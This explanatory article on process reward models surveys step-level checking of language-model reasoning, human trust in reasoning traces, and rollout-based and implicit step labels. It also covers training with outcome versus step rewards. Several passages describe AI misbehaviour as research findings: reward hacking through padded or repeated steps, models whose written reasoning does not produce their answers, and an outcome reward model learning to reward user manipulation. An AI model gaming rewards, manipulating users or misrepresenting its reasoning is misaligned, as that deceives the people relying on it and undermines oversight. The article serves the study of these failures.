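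This calculation assumes that the checker catches 80% of the errors the system actually makes. It will catch fewer if it shares some of the system's blind spots. The table shows what happens if the checker misses every error caused by these shared blind spots but still catches 80% of the others. The last column adds a second checker with the same blind spots. The two checkers' other mistakes are independent, and the reader accepts only answers that both checkers pass.

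| Share of wrong answers due to shared blind spots | Error after one checker | Error after two checkers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 2.1% |
| A quarter | 16.0% | 12.9% |
| Half | 22.2% | 21.6% |
| All | 32.3% | 34.6% |

If a quarter of the errors are shared, an accepted answer is only 84% likely to be right, and the reader in the example should no longer act on it. A second checker helps a lot when there are no shared blind spots, but it adds almost nothing when half the errors are shared. If all the errors are shared, the error rate among accepted answers rises above the original 30%, because the checkers reject only right answers.

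A developer who tests the checker only on planted mistakes can easily miss this, so the test should use wrong answers that the system actually gave. If readers will treat the checker's scores as probabilities, the test should also measure how accurate those probabilities are. Lightman and colleagues found that their process reward model (PRM) rated steps as correct somewhat too often, so when they used it to label solutions, they counted a step as wrong if the PRM gave even a 20% chance that it was.

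### Whether reading the steps improves people's judgement

The person checking the answer is often the person who asked the question. Showing them the model's steps helps only if it makes them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it can easily make them trust right and wrong answers alike more.

In *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022) tested this with questions that combine two facts, such as who the mother of a certain company's co-founder is. They asked a small model the whole question, then separately asked it who the co-founder was and who that person's mother was. Fifty people judged whether the model's answer to the whole question was right, for 100 questions, half of which it had answered correctly.

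People who saw only the question and answer judged correctly 58.2% of the time. Adding the sub-questions alone made no clear difference (56.6%), but adding the model's answers to them raised accuracy to 63.5%. The results imply that people accepted about 83% of right answers with or without this added information, while the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from roughly 67% to 55%. The information therefore helped people judge which answers to trust, though they still accepted more than half of the wrong ones.

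The sub-answers were useful because the model answered more sub-questions correctly when its main answer was right (85%) than when it was wrong (64%). They helped only when the sub-questions were good. With sub-questions written by three automatic methods, people's accuracy was between 53% and 58%, no better than with the answer alone.

Xie and colleagues used separate questions as probes, but users of current systems see the model's own reasoning or a summary of it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several such explanations. They gave 125 high-school graduates difficult science and maths problems with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves, and they earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

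| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Traces raised people's acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. That is an improvement, and it doesn't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their warning fits the one-sided argument better, since it raised acceptance of both. But each condition had only 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong answers between them, so the rise in acceptance of wrong answers from 54% to 58% comes to about four judgements. The apparent benefit of hearing both sides comes to about seven,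 so both effects are uncertain.

People were poor judges of whether a trace had helped them. When they said the trace was helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it wasn't helpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

Other studies give more reason to worry about explanations. Palod and colleagues cite 2025 work by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people trusted an AI more and relied more on its answers when they had a model-written explanation than when they had only the source document.

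Some errors are also much harder to notice than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a model's reasoning about a moral question accompanied by a picture, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. People noticed 69% of planted contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of omissions of something important. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations, so some of the errors they caught were probably guesses. A confident tone made people less likely to notice errors but didn't change how much they said they trusted the system.

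Models given the same task were also worst at noticing omissions, which were the most common error in the reasoning models produced naturally. If this holds for other kinds of question, a person and a model checking the same trace may both miss an omission. Moral questions are an extreme case, since no calculation can expose the mistake, but the missing number of arms in the trial example would also be easy to overlook.

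### When the written reasoning did not produce the answer

A reader who does notice a false step still has to know whether the answer depended on it. In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues could strengthen that dependence by splitting questions into parts, at some cost in accuracy. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, measured it in 12 open reasoning models, using 7,186 questions on subjects from code to law. The test works like this:

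1. The model answers the question normally.
2. The researchers start its reasoning again with a ready-made, flawed argument for a different answer, and the model continues from there.
3. A second model works out which answer each part of both outputs supports.

The model counts as faithful on a question if it meets three conditions. First, its reasoning and final answer must agree in the normal output. Second, they must agree in the output after the flawed argument, and that output must identify what was wrong if the model changes its position. Third, the flawed argument must have changed either the model's later reasoning or its answer.

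By this measure, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B was faithful 73% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 28%, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. Code and maths had the lowest scores, at 24% and 28%, and legal questions the highest, at 70%.

Most failures occurred after the researchers had inserted the flawed argument, often because the model returned to the right answer without mentioning the flaw. Inconsistency in the normal outputs was comparatively rare, so these figures do not mean that half of all ordinary reasoning has no effect on the answer. The last condition is also questionable because, taken literally, a model would fail it by spotting the inserted flaw, explaining it and returning to its original answer, which is what a user would want.

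The comparison between training methods is more informative, because the same test applied to each version of a model. Adding reinforcement learning after ordinary fine-tuning lowered faithfulness from 60% to 46% in MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% in Olmo-3-7B. Han and colleagues suggest that the usual rewards for format and a correct answer don't encourage a model to keep its reasoning consistent with its conclusion. They also found almost no correlation between accuracy and faithfulness (0.09) after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. A high benchmark score is therefore no sign that a model's answers follow from its written reasoning. These results cover only open models, because the main test requires editing the model's reasoning, which the companies behind closed models make difficult.

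How much this matters depends on how the reader uses the trace. Some traces contain everything needed to check the answer. If a trace quotes the paper's statement that the trial had three equal arms and then calculates 34/40 = 85%, the reader can confirm both, so how the model arrived at the number doesn't matter. When a trace is long or specialised, the reader usually can't check every step and takes careful-looking work as a sign that the answer is sound. That inference is reliable only to the extent that the answer depends on the reasoning shown.

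## Turning judgements of steps into training data

Training a model on judgements of its steps takes thousands of labels, whereas a reader deciding whether to trust an answer needs only one verdict. PRM800K, the collection by Lightman and colleagues, has about 800,000 labels. Labels can come from people, rollouts, another model that judges each step, or indirectly from a record of which final answers were right. These sources measure different things, so a step that a person marks as false can still get a good label from rollouts.

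### People marking the first major mistake

Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a grade-school maths problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, and asked for the first step with a major mistake. A mistake was major if the step stated something incorrect, or if the model could no longer reach the correct solution without undoing that step. Every step before the marked one got the label "correct", and the marked step and all later ones got "incorrect". Each label therefore describes the whole solution up to that step, so even valid steps after the mistake count as incorrect.

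The clause about undoing a step adds a criterion other than truth. In the trial example, the selected paragraph contains no false statement, but the second call can reach 85% from it only by guessing the number of arms. An annotator could reasonably mark step 1 for that reason. The physicists in Yeadon and colleagues' study, who looked for the first false claim, would mark step 2.

Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the entry test by finding the first mistake in at least three of four solutions. Uesato and colleagues also dropped annotators who often disagreed with the others, and the rest chose the same first mistake 92% of the time. This is far above the 43% in the physics study, probably because school maths is easier and the annotators had a solution in front of them. The work produced 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. Such labels get more expensive as traces get longer. Yang, Fu and colleagues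 (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, add that on tasks near the limit of expert ability, people may need a model's help to find the errors at all.

### Rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with a model that finishes the solution from a given step. They call this model the completer. To label step *i*, the completer reads the question and steps 1 to *i* and writes *N* separate continuations, which end in answers *a*₁ to *a*ₙ. If *A* is the reference answer, the label is the share of continuations that reach it:

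*yᵢ* = (1/*N*) × Σⱼ 1[*aⱼ* = *A*]

where 1[*aⱼ* = *A*] is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. This is a soft label, and it estimates *V*, the value of that point in the trace, for the completer. A hard label is cruder. It is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the answer and 0 if none does. Wang, Li and colleagues used *N* = 8 and trained their process reward model (PRM) on hard labels, mainly because this let them use a standard training set-up.

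Suppose a solution has three steps before its answer, and the completer writes eight continuations from each point:

| Steps given to the completer | Correct continuations | Soft label | Hard label | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 | needs rollouts from the question alone |
| 1 and 2 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | −0.625 |

Step 3 caused most of the drop in value, and its score as a change in value is 1/8 − 6/8 = −0.625. The hard label still marks the step as good because one continuation from it reached the answer.

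With eight continuations, the estimates are rough. The standard error of a soft label is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), where *p* is the true chance of success and *N* is the number of continuations. For *p* = 0.5 and *N* = 8, this is about 0.18. A change in value combines two such estimates, so its error can reach 0.25. The fall of 0.625 is too large to be noise, but a fall from 6/8 to 5/8 would be almost no evidence of a real drop. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) found that a small budget is better spent on more solutions, and that running more continuations per step is better only when the budget is large.

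Labelling a 16-step solution with eight continuations per step takes 128 continuations. If the final answer is wrong and the trainer only wants to find the first error, a binary search needs far fewer. The completer starts from the middle of the solution. If any continuation reaches the correct answer, the error probably comes later; otherwise, it probably comes earlier. Each test halves the steps left to search, so four tests, or 32 continuations, are enough for 16 steps. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) credits this shortcut to an earlier method called OmegaPRM.

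### How rollouts mislabel steps

A rollout label depends on how the completer continues from a step, so a false step can get a good label. If the completer's input includes the whole paper on the drug trial, it may continue from the false line about two arms, then find the third arm and correct the error. In the version where nobody withdrew, it can reach the right answer without correcting the error, so the false line gets a perfect label.

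A sound step can get a bad label if the completer is weak. Suppose the second call correctly writes that the paragraph doesn't give the number of arms, which is the most useful thing it could write. If the completer then guesses two arms every time, the step still scores 0 out of 8.

Hard labels can both mark false steps as good and mark sound steps as bad. If the completer recovers from a false step 10% of the time, that step has a 34% chance of being labelled good with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with 16. If a problem is so hard that the completer succeeds only 5% of the time from a sound step, that step has a 66% chance of being labelled bad with eight continuations.

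Wang, Li and colleagues saw the first of these effects. They labelled 160 steps of school maths by hand, and hard labels from a large completer matched their labels 86% of the time at *N* = 4. Agreement fell when they added more continuations, which they attributed to false steps getting good labels. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones as *N* grew, although PRMs trained on hard or soft labels chose answers about equally well. Completers produced better labels when they were larger or had already trained on the questions.

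Rollouts should work best on school maths, since a large completer rarely fails on it by accident. Zhang and colleagues also tested PRMs on harder problems. The table shows how often each PRM accepted a sound solution and how often it found the exact first error in a flawed one, on the easiest and hardest parts of ProcessBench.

| Source of the training labels | Sound solutions passed, school maths | Sound solutions passed, olympiad | Errors found, school maths | Errors found, olympiad |
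|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Zhang and colleagues) | 91.2% | 54.4% | 62.3% | 12.1% |
| Rollouts (Wang, Li and colleagues) | 95.9% | 95.0% | 46.4% | 4.0% |
| Model judge | 99.0% | 95.4% | 44.0% | 22.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 95.3% | 86.3% | 53.1% | 29.8% |

On school maths, the PRM trained on Zhang and colleagues' rollouts found the most errors. On olympiad problems it rejected almost half of the sound solutions, as one would expect if sound steps in its training data had often been labelled wrong because the completer failed. But the PRM trained on Wang, Li and colleagues' labels passed nearly everything and found almost no errors, so rollout labels can make a PRM too lenient as well as too strict. The PRM trained on human labels did best on hard problems, with less than a third as much data as Zhang and colleagues' rollouts provided. This comparison is imperfect because the human labels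 covered different problems and solutions.

Wang, Li and colleagues had reported the opposite, that their automatic labels beat PRM800K. But they measured only how well the PRM chose among finished answers, and their dataset was four times as large. PRM800K also contains GPT-4's solutions, while the candidates in their test came from weaker open models, and a PRM may judge solutions less well when they differ from the ones it trained on.

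### A model as the judge

For the third row of the table, Zhang and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter model read each solution and judge every step. This method needs no continuations and doesn't penalise a sound step just because the rest of the problem is hard, but it is limited by the judge's ability to spot errors. *SCAN* (2025) describes the approach as distilling a large model's skill at finding errors into a smaller one. The smaller model is also likely to miss the errors that the large one misses.

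Rollouts and judges tend to make different mistakes, so each can be used to check the other. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if both methods put the first error in the same place or both found none. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions survived, and a PRM trained on these did about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Hard and soft rollout labels gave similar results before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards, probably because the filter had removed many of the false steps from which the completer still reached the right answer.

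*StepWiser* (2025) trains a judge on step labels that come from checking the final answers of rollouts. A judge can also label steps when nobody knows the correct answer, which these rollouts can't do because their final answers have to be checked against it.

### Step scores from outcome labels alone

Copying the outcome is the easiest way to label steps. *FreePRM* (2025) labels every step correct if the final answer is right and incorrect if it is wrong. This rule marks the sound subtraction in step 3 as incorrect in the trace that ends at 90%, and the false line about two arms as correct in the version where nobody withdrew. To reduce the effect of such errors, *FreePRM* adds a "buffer probability", which lets the model leave a step undecided.

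Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, found a less crude way to do it. They start with two copies of a language model. One, the reference model π_ref, stays fixed. The other, π, trains on whole solutions labelled right or wrong. The score of a solution *y* is

*r*(*y*) = β × log(π(*y*) ÷ π_ref(*y*))

where π(*y*) is the probability that the trained copy gives to the text of the solution and β is a constant. Training raises this score for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others. Since the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts, the score of a solution splits into scores for its steps:

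score of step *t* = β × log(π(step *t*, given the text before it) ÷ π_ref(step *t*, given the text before it)).

With β at 0.05, as in their experiments, a step that training has made 20 times less likely scores −0.15. They call the result an implicit PRM. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for any method that infers step scores without step labels.

Yuan and colleagues proved that the running total of these step scores always lies between the average score of the solutions the reference model would go on to write, which corresponds to a soft label, and the highest score among them, which corresponds to a hard label. They argue that a value in between should be more accurate because hard labels are too generous and soft labels too harsh, but this doesn't follow from the proof. The proof concerns scores that the model has learned, and if the model scores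 whole solutions badly, its step scores will be bad too. Training also checks only the total for each solution, so a model can get the total right while dividing it wrongly among the steps.

In their experiments, each scorer chose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to competition maths problems. The best of their four versions, which was trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions, averaged 50.4%, compared with 47.8% for their recreation of Math-Shepherd. The weakest averaged 45.7%, about the same as choosing by the probability the untrained reference model assigned to each step (45.8%). So the method works, but how well depends a lot on the details of training. Another version scored 48.4% and needed about 39 times less computation than Math-Shepherd to collect data and train.

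Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to an implicit PRM did not improve it. Yuan and colleagues caution against concluding that step labels are useless, since these labels were noisy and a different way of training on them might have worked. They also tested the PRM only on selecting answers, where scorers that differ greatly at finding errors can perform similarly.

### The first direct comparison

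In 2022, Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of outcome and process feedback on a task in ordinary language, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The version with the least process feedback started from a prompt with five worked examples. The model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem and was trained on the ones with right answers, and this was repeated up to five times. The main process-based version was trained on solutions written by people.

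At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions and either took a majority vote or used a reward model to weight the votes. The outcome reward model (ORM) was trained on labels like FreePRM's, which mark each step by whether the final answer was right, while the PRM was trained on the human labels. Some models were also trained by reinforcement learning on the solutions or steps that a reward model scored highest.

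| Training | How the answer was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Prompt, then ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Human solutions, then final answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
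| Human solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

The two kinds of feedback produced similar final-answer error rates, at 23.5% and 22.3% with a majority vote, and 16.6% and 14.8% with an ORM. Final answers required only one to four tokens of human input per question, compared with hundreds for a written solution.

Trace error, the share of right answers with at least one wrong step, differed much more. In their main comparison, Uesato and colleagues report 12.4% for the best model trained directly on final answers and 3.8% with process feedback. One of the bad traces answered a question about how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the right answer, 12.

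The size of this gap is very uncertain. Two annotators read about 200 right answers from each model. The low end of each range counts only traces in which both found an error, and the high end counts traces in which either did. In the main comparison, the range is 0.5% to 7.1% for the process-trained model and 2.1% to 22.8% for the other model. The process-trained model did better at both ends, but the ranges overlap, and the low ends represent only about one trace and four traces. The annotators' agreement on whether a right answer had a flawed trace was low (a kappa of 0.34, which corrects for chance).

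The headline comparison also omits an important row of the table. A model that first learned from human solutions and then trained on final answers had a trace error of 3.7%, about the same as the 3.8% with PRM feedback. The 12.4% is for a model that had seen only the five worked solutions in its prompt. The human solutions seem to have done more than the later step labels to keep the reasoning sound. Those solutions are also a form of process feedback, so the broader conclusion holds, but the experiment doesn't show that labelling a model's own steps adds much once it has learned from good examples.

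### Why the outcome model learned to judge steps

The ORM agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the outcome labels it was trained on. Part of this gap comes from how outcome labels are assigned. If a solution goes wrong at step 6, its first step is still labelled "incorrect". An ORM given only that step has no information about the later mistake, so it will probably rate the step as correct, as a person would.

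That can't be the whole explanation, because Uesato and colleagues found much the same pattern when they looked only at the last step, where the ORM had the whole solution as input. They suggest that the model finds it easier to recognise a bad step than to work out the answer and compare. The ORM therefore seems to have acted as a rough PRM, which would also explain why choosing solutions with it cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%, and why training on its scores instead of final answers cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%.

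They warn that this may be specific to maths, where a false step usually ruins the answer. In other kinds of work, a bad step can improve the measured result. For example, a system that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings, and an ORM would then learn to reward the manipulation.

The reward models' scores were also a good guide to when the system should abstain. With the PRM scoring a model trained on human solutions, final-answer error was 14.1%. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, error on the rest fell to 2.7%. For every 100 questions, it withheld about 12 of the 14 wrong answers, along with about 18 right ones. Abstaining helped less for the model trained only on final answers, whose error fell about threefold instead of fivefold. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a reward model can judge an answer better when the steps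 behind it are sound.

### Whether step labels make learning easier in principle

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that a learner doesn't necessarily need far more traces when only the outcomes are labelled, even though an outcome label seems to carry much less information than labels on every step. If the data covers enough of what the trained model will do, the number of extra traces grows only as a fixed power of the number of steps, not exponentially.

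In their set-up, every step earns a hidden reward, and the learner sees a fixed collection of traces with only the total reward *R* for each. The learner looks for step rewards that add up to the right totals, by minimising the squared difference between the predicted total and *R*. Then, for any policy π (a rule for choosing the next step), and with probability at least 1 − δ,

|*J*_learned(π) − *J*(π)| ≤ *c* × *H*^(3/2) × √(*C* × log(*M*/δ) ÷ *n*)

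- *J*(π) is the average total reward that π really earns, and *J*_learned(π) is the average according to the learned step rewards.
- *H* is the number of steps in a trace.
- *C* measures coverage. For every situation and step, divide how often π takes that step there by how often the policy that produced the data did. *C* is the largest of these ratios.
- *M* is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which has to be the true one.
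- δ is the chance that the bound fails.
- *n* is the number of traces, and *c* is a constant.

Doubling the length of the traces multiplies the bound by about 2.8, and offsetting that increase requires eight times as many traces. If *C* is 4 instead of 1, the same bound requires four times as many traces. If π ever takes a step that is missing from the data, *C* is infinite and the bound is useless.

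This is hard to prove because errors can cancel. If the learned reward is 0.3 too high at one step and 0.3 too low at another, the total is still right. Jia and colleagues address this by using different traces that pass through the same situation. Suppose some traces reach a situation by opening A and others by opening B, and from there each continues with ending C or D. The totals for A+C and B+C differ by the difference in reward between A and B, and the totals for A+D and B+D must differ by the same amount. The learner can still move a fixed amount of reward from both openings to both endings, but that doesn't change any total.

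Earlier analyses often compared whole traces instead of single steps. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each step of a 20-step trace, it is about a million times as likely to write that trace. *C* can be far smaller because it combines the probabilities of all the routes that lead to the same situation.

A language model's chain of thought mostly lacks such shared situations, though. The model sees everything it has written so far, so two different openings never lead to the same situation, and at the last step *C* compares whole traces. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in discussing models that generate text token by token. In the worst case, outcome feedback still does about as well as process feedback, because *C* also limits what a learner can get from step labels, but both guarantees may then be too weak to be useful. The theorem fits a split task better.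 In the trial example, the second call sees only the question and one paragraph, so every route to the same paragraph leads to the same situation.

Jia and colleagues' bound concerns only the average reward, so it is compatible with *The Critical Horizon*, in which the number of runs needed to detect a bad step grows exponentially with the step's distance from the outcome. When a step has almost no effect on the outcome, missing it hardly changes the average reward. The bound therefore doesn't help a developer who wants to find and repair that step.

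### Why changes in value work as rewards

Jia and colleagues also studied rollout scores as step rewards. In reinforcement learning, the change in value that a step brings about is its advantage:

*A*(step) = value after the step − value before it.

The advantages along a solution sum to its final result (0 or 1) minus the starting value. In the example with eight continuations, suppose the completer solves the problem 70% of the time from the question alone, so the starting value is 0.7. The three steps then change the value by +0.05, 0 and −0.625, which leaves it at 0.125. If the solution ends with a wrong answer, the last change is −0.125 and the changes sum to −0.7. If it ends with a right answer, the last change is +0.875 and they sum to 0.3. Since the starting value is the same for every solution to that problem, the solution with the highest sum also has the best result.

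Raw values don't have this property and can mislead, as a small example from Jia and colleagues shows. A solver chooses approach B or approach C, then finishes it well or badly. B earns 1 if finished well and 0 if finished badly, while C earns 2/3 if finished well and 1/2 if finished badly. The values come from a policy that always finishes badly, so at the start B has a value of 0 and C has a value of 1/2.

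| Approach and finish | True result | Sum of values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, finished well | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B, finished badly | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| C, finished well | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| C, finished badly | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A learner that maximises the sum of values chooses C and earns 2/3. One that maximises the sum of advantages chooses B and earns 1, even though the advantages come from the same bad policy. Summing values fails because it counts C's prospects twice, once at the start and again at the end. Within a single situation, the value before the step is the same for every option, so values and advantages rank the options identically.

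### Whose progress to measure

The choice of policy used to compute advantages matters a great deal in practice, though in theory any policy will do. Setlur and colleagues call the policy that writes the continuations the prover, and argue that it should not be the model being trained. Standard reinforcement learning on final answers already weights each step by how much it changes the model's own chance of success, so adding that quantity again as a step reward does not change the direction of learning.

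The prover also has to be moderately strong. A very strong prover succeeds from almost any point, even after a false or useless step, and a very weak one fails from every point, so in both cases its value hardly changes. One way to adjust the strength is to give the prover *K* attempts and count a success if any of them is right, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Suppose a bad step lowers the chance of success on one attempt from 20% to 5%. The step scores −0.15 with one attempt, −0.40 with four, −0.19 with 32 and −0.006 with 100.

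This also explains how Setlur and colleagues' advice fits with a theorem that allows any policy. The theorem assumes the learned scores are close to the true advantages. With eight continuations, sampling error would hide a true change of 0.006 but probably not one of 0.40.

Setlur and colleagues tested their scores by using them to guide a search that extended each of a limited number of partial solutions with several possible next steps and kept the best results. A prover with four attempts worked better than one with two or 32. For their largest model, with 27 billion parameters, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than the 27-billion-parameter one. The guided search was 8% to 10% more accurate than having an ORM choose among complete solutions. Some of that gain may come from searching step by step rather than from the scores, but the method also needed about an eighth of the computation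 of a similar search that used only raw values.

### Sound reasoning as a goal in itself

The theorem by Jia and colleagues covers a fixed collection of traces, whereas many trainers generate new ones as the model changes. It also assumes that the learner can find the step rewards that fit best. Jia and colleagues suggest that any advantage of process supervision in experiments probably comes from the algorithms, not from a lack of information in outcome labels. That may be right, but process supervision could still be useful with the algorithms trainers have now.

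A more basic limit is that the theorem treats the total reward as the goal. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a sound trace and a flawed trace with the same right answer are equally good, and more data of the same kind would not change that. Step labels from people can reflect a different goal, sound reasoning, but the theorem doesn't compare outcome labels with step labels of that kind.

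Setlur and colleagues reject that goal for training and search. They argue that a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer, and that a step reward should encourage whatever makes success more likely. This is reasonable if only the answer matters, but it would be a poor rule for a maths tutor, because students will copy the steps, or for the system that reads trial reports, because it may assume two arms again on a paper where patients did withdraw.

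In school maths, the goals of right answers and sound reasoning mostly coincide because false steps tend to produce wrong answers. Even an outcome reward model (ORM), which is trained only on whether final answers are correct, learned to penalise false steps. In tasks where false steps more often lead to right answers, a trainer who cares about the reasoning has more need to pay for labels that judge the steps themselves.

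## Rewarding reasoning steps during training

When a trainer uses a checker's scores as the reward, training makes high-scoring work more common, including work that scores well only because the checker is wrong. Suppose a checker gives full marks to one kind of bad solution, which makes up 0.3% of a model's output. Someone who uses the checker to judge answers will rarely see this kind of solution. But if each round of training doubles its odds, it will make up about three quarters of the model's output after ten rounds. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the policy (the model being trained) earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

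### One training loop with three rewards

Many trainers use a loop called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO):

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem.
2. A reward function scores each solution.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives a relative score.
4. An update makes solutions with positive relative scores more likely and the others less likely.

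Suppose nobody withdrew from the drug arm of the trial and 6 patients withdrew from another arm, so the right answer is 100%. The model writes four solutions, and a process reward model (PRM) scores their steps. The last three columns show the relative scores under three rewards.

| Solution | Answer | Average step score | Outcome reward only | Step reward only | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
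| Three arms, 40 of 40 finished | 100% (right) | 0.9 | +1.00 | +1.27 | +1.19 |
| Two arms, 60 of 60 finished | 100% (right) | 0.6 | +1.00 | −0.12 | +0.73 |
| Three arms, but subtracts the other arm's withdrawals | 85% (wrong) | 0.7 | −1.00 | +0.35 | −0.65 |
| Two arms, and subtracts the other arm's withdrawals | 90% (wrong) | 0.3 | −1.00 | −1.50 | −1.27 |

Outcome reward alone encourages the solution that assumes two arms as much as the sound one, while step reward alone encourages a solution with a wrong answer. Adding the two rewards ranks the solutions sensibly, but only because these step scores are reasonable and the model hasn't yet trained against them.

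Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, express the weakness of outcome reward in a formula. Let α be the share of solutions with valid reasoning, and ε the chance that invalid reasoning reaches the right answer anyway. If valid reasoning always succeeds, the average reward is

α + ε(1 − α).

With α = 0.6 and ε = 0.2, the average outcome reward is 0.68. It rises to 0.80 if the model reasons validly more often (α = 0.75) or if it gets better at reaching right answers through invalid reasoning (ε = 0.5), so outcome reward can't be used to tell the two apart.

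### How padding earns a reward

Step rewards have a different weakness. They can favor a padded solution with an error over a sound one, most clearly when the trainer adds up the scores. Suppose a sound solution has four steps that score 0.9 each, for a total of 3.6. Another solution has one false step that scores 0.1 and ten harmless restatements of the question that score 0.95 each, for a total of 9.6. The second solution would still score higher if the sound one got an extra point for its right answer.

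Averaging the scores weakens the incentive to pad but doesn't remove it. The padded solution averages 0.87, but with 20 restatements it averages 0.91 and beats the sound one. Multiplying the scores encourages the model to write fewer steps. The four sound steps have a product of 0.66, so the model could do better by writing the whole solution as one block that scores 0.9. Rewarding changes in value avoids the problem in principle, because a restatement doesn't change the chance of success and so gets no reward.

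Padding also happens in practice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques, with a process reward for resembling critiques by people. When the reward measured how many of the human points the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A later version of the reward also penalised irrelevant points, but after long training the model repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The developers then told the scoring model to check for repetition first, which fixes this problem but doesn't prevent the model from finding other ways to raise its process reward.

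### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards

The Chinese lab DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing its reasoning model R1 and gave them up. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, give three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and labelling by people doesn't scale.
- A PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra computation and complicates the whole process.

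The DeepSeek-R1 paper reports that process reward models (PRMs) are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but that their benefit in large-scale training was too small to justify the added computation. One version of the model, R1-Zero, was trained by reinforcement learning without first studying worked solutions, and it scored 77.9% on AIME 2024, a hard American maths competition. This shows that step rewards aren't necessary for high accuracy, though the score doesn't measure how sound the reasoning was.

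Guo and colleagues caution that their failed attempts do not prove the approach can't work. "Inevitably" also seems too strong, because the damage depends on how much the step scores control training, and two later methods give them much less control.

### Letting the answer check decide

Ye and colleagues use step scores only to choose which solutions to train on. Their method, PROF, has the model write more solutions than training will use and separates those with right answers from those with wrong ones. Among solutions with right answers, it keeps those with the highest average step scores and discards any written as a single block or in too many steps. Among solutions with wrong answers, one version keeps a random selection and another keeps those with the lowest step scores. The model then trains on a roughly even mix of the two groups, using outcome reward alone.

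The table gives average accuracy on five maths tests for PROF, ordinary GRPO, and a blend that adds average step scores to the outcome reward.

| Model | GRPO | Blended reward | PROF, random wrong answers | PROF, lowest-scoring wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

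The blend did worse than training without step scores, and the model trained on it wrote longer and longer solutions full of repetition. The blend did worst on LLaMA, perhaps because the PRM was trained on solutions by Qwen models. PROF's gains over GRPO are modest, and one version did worse than GRPO on LLaMA. PROF also generates and scores solutions that it then discards, but it still beat GRPO by almost 2% when Ye and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computation.

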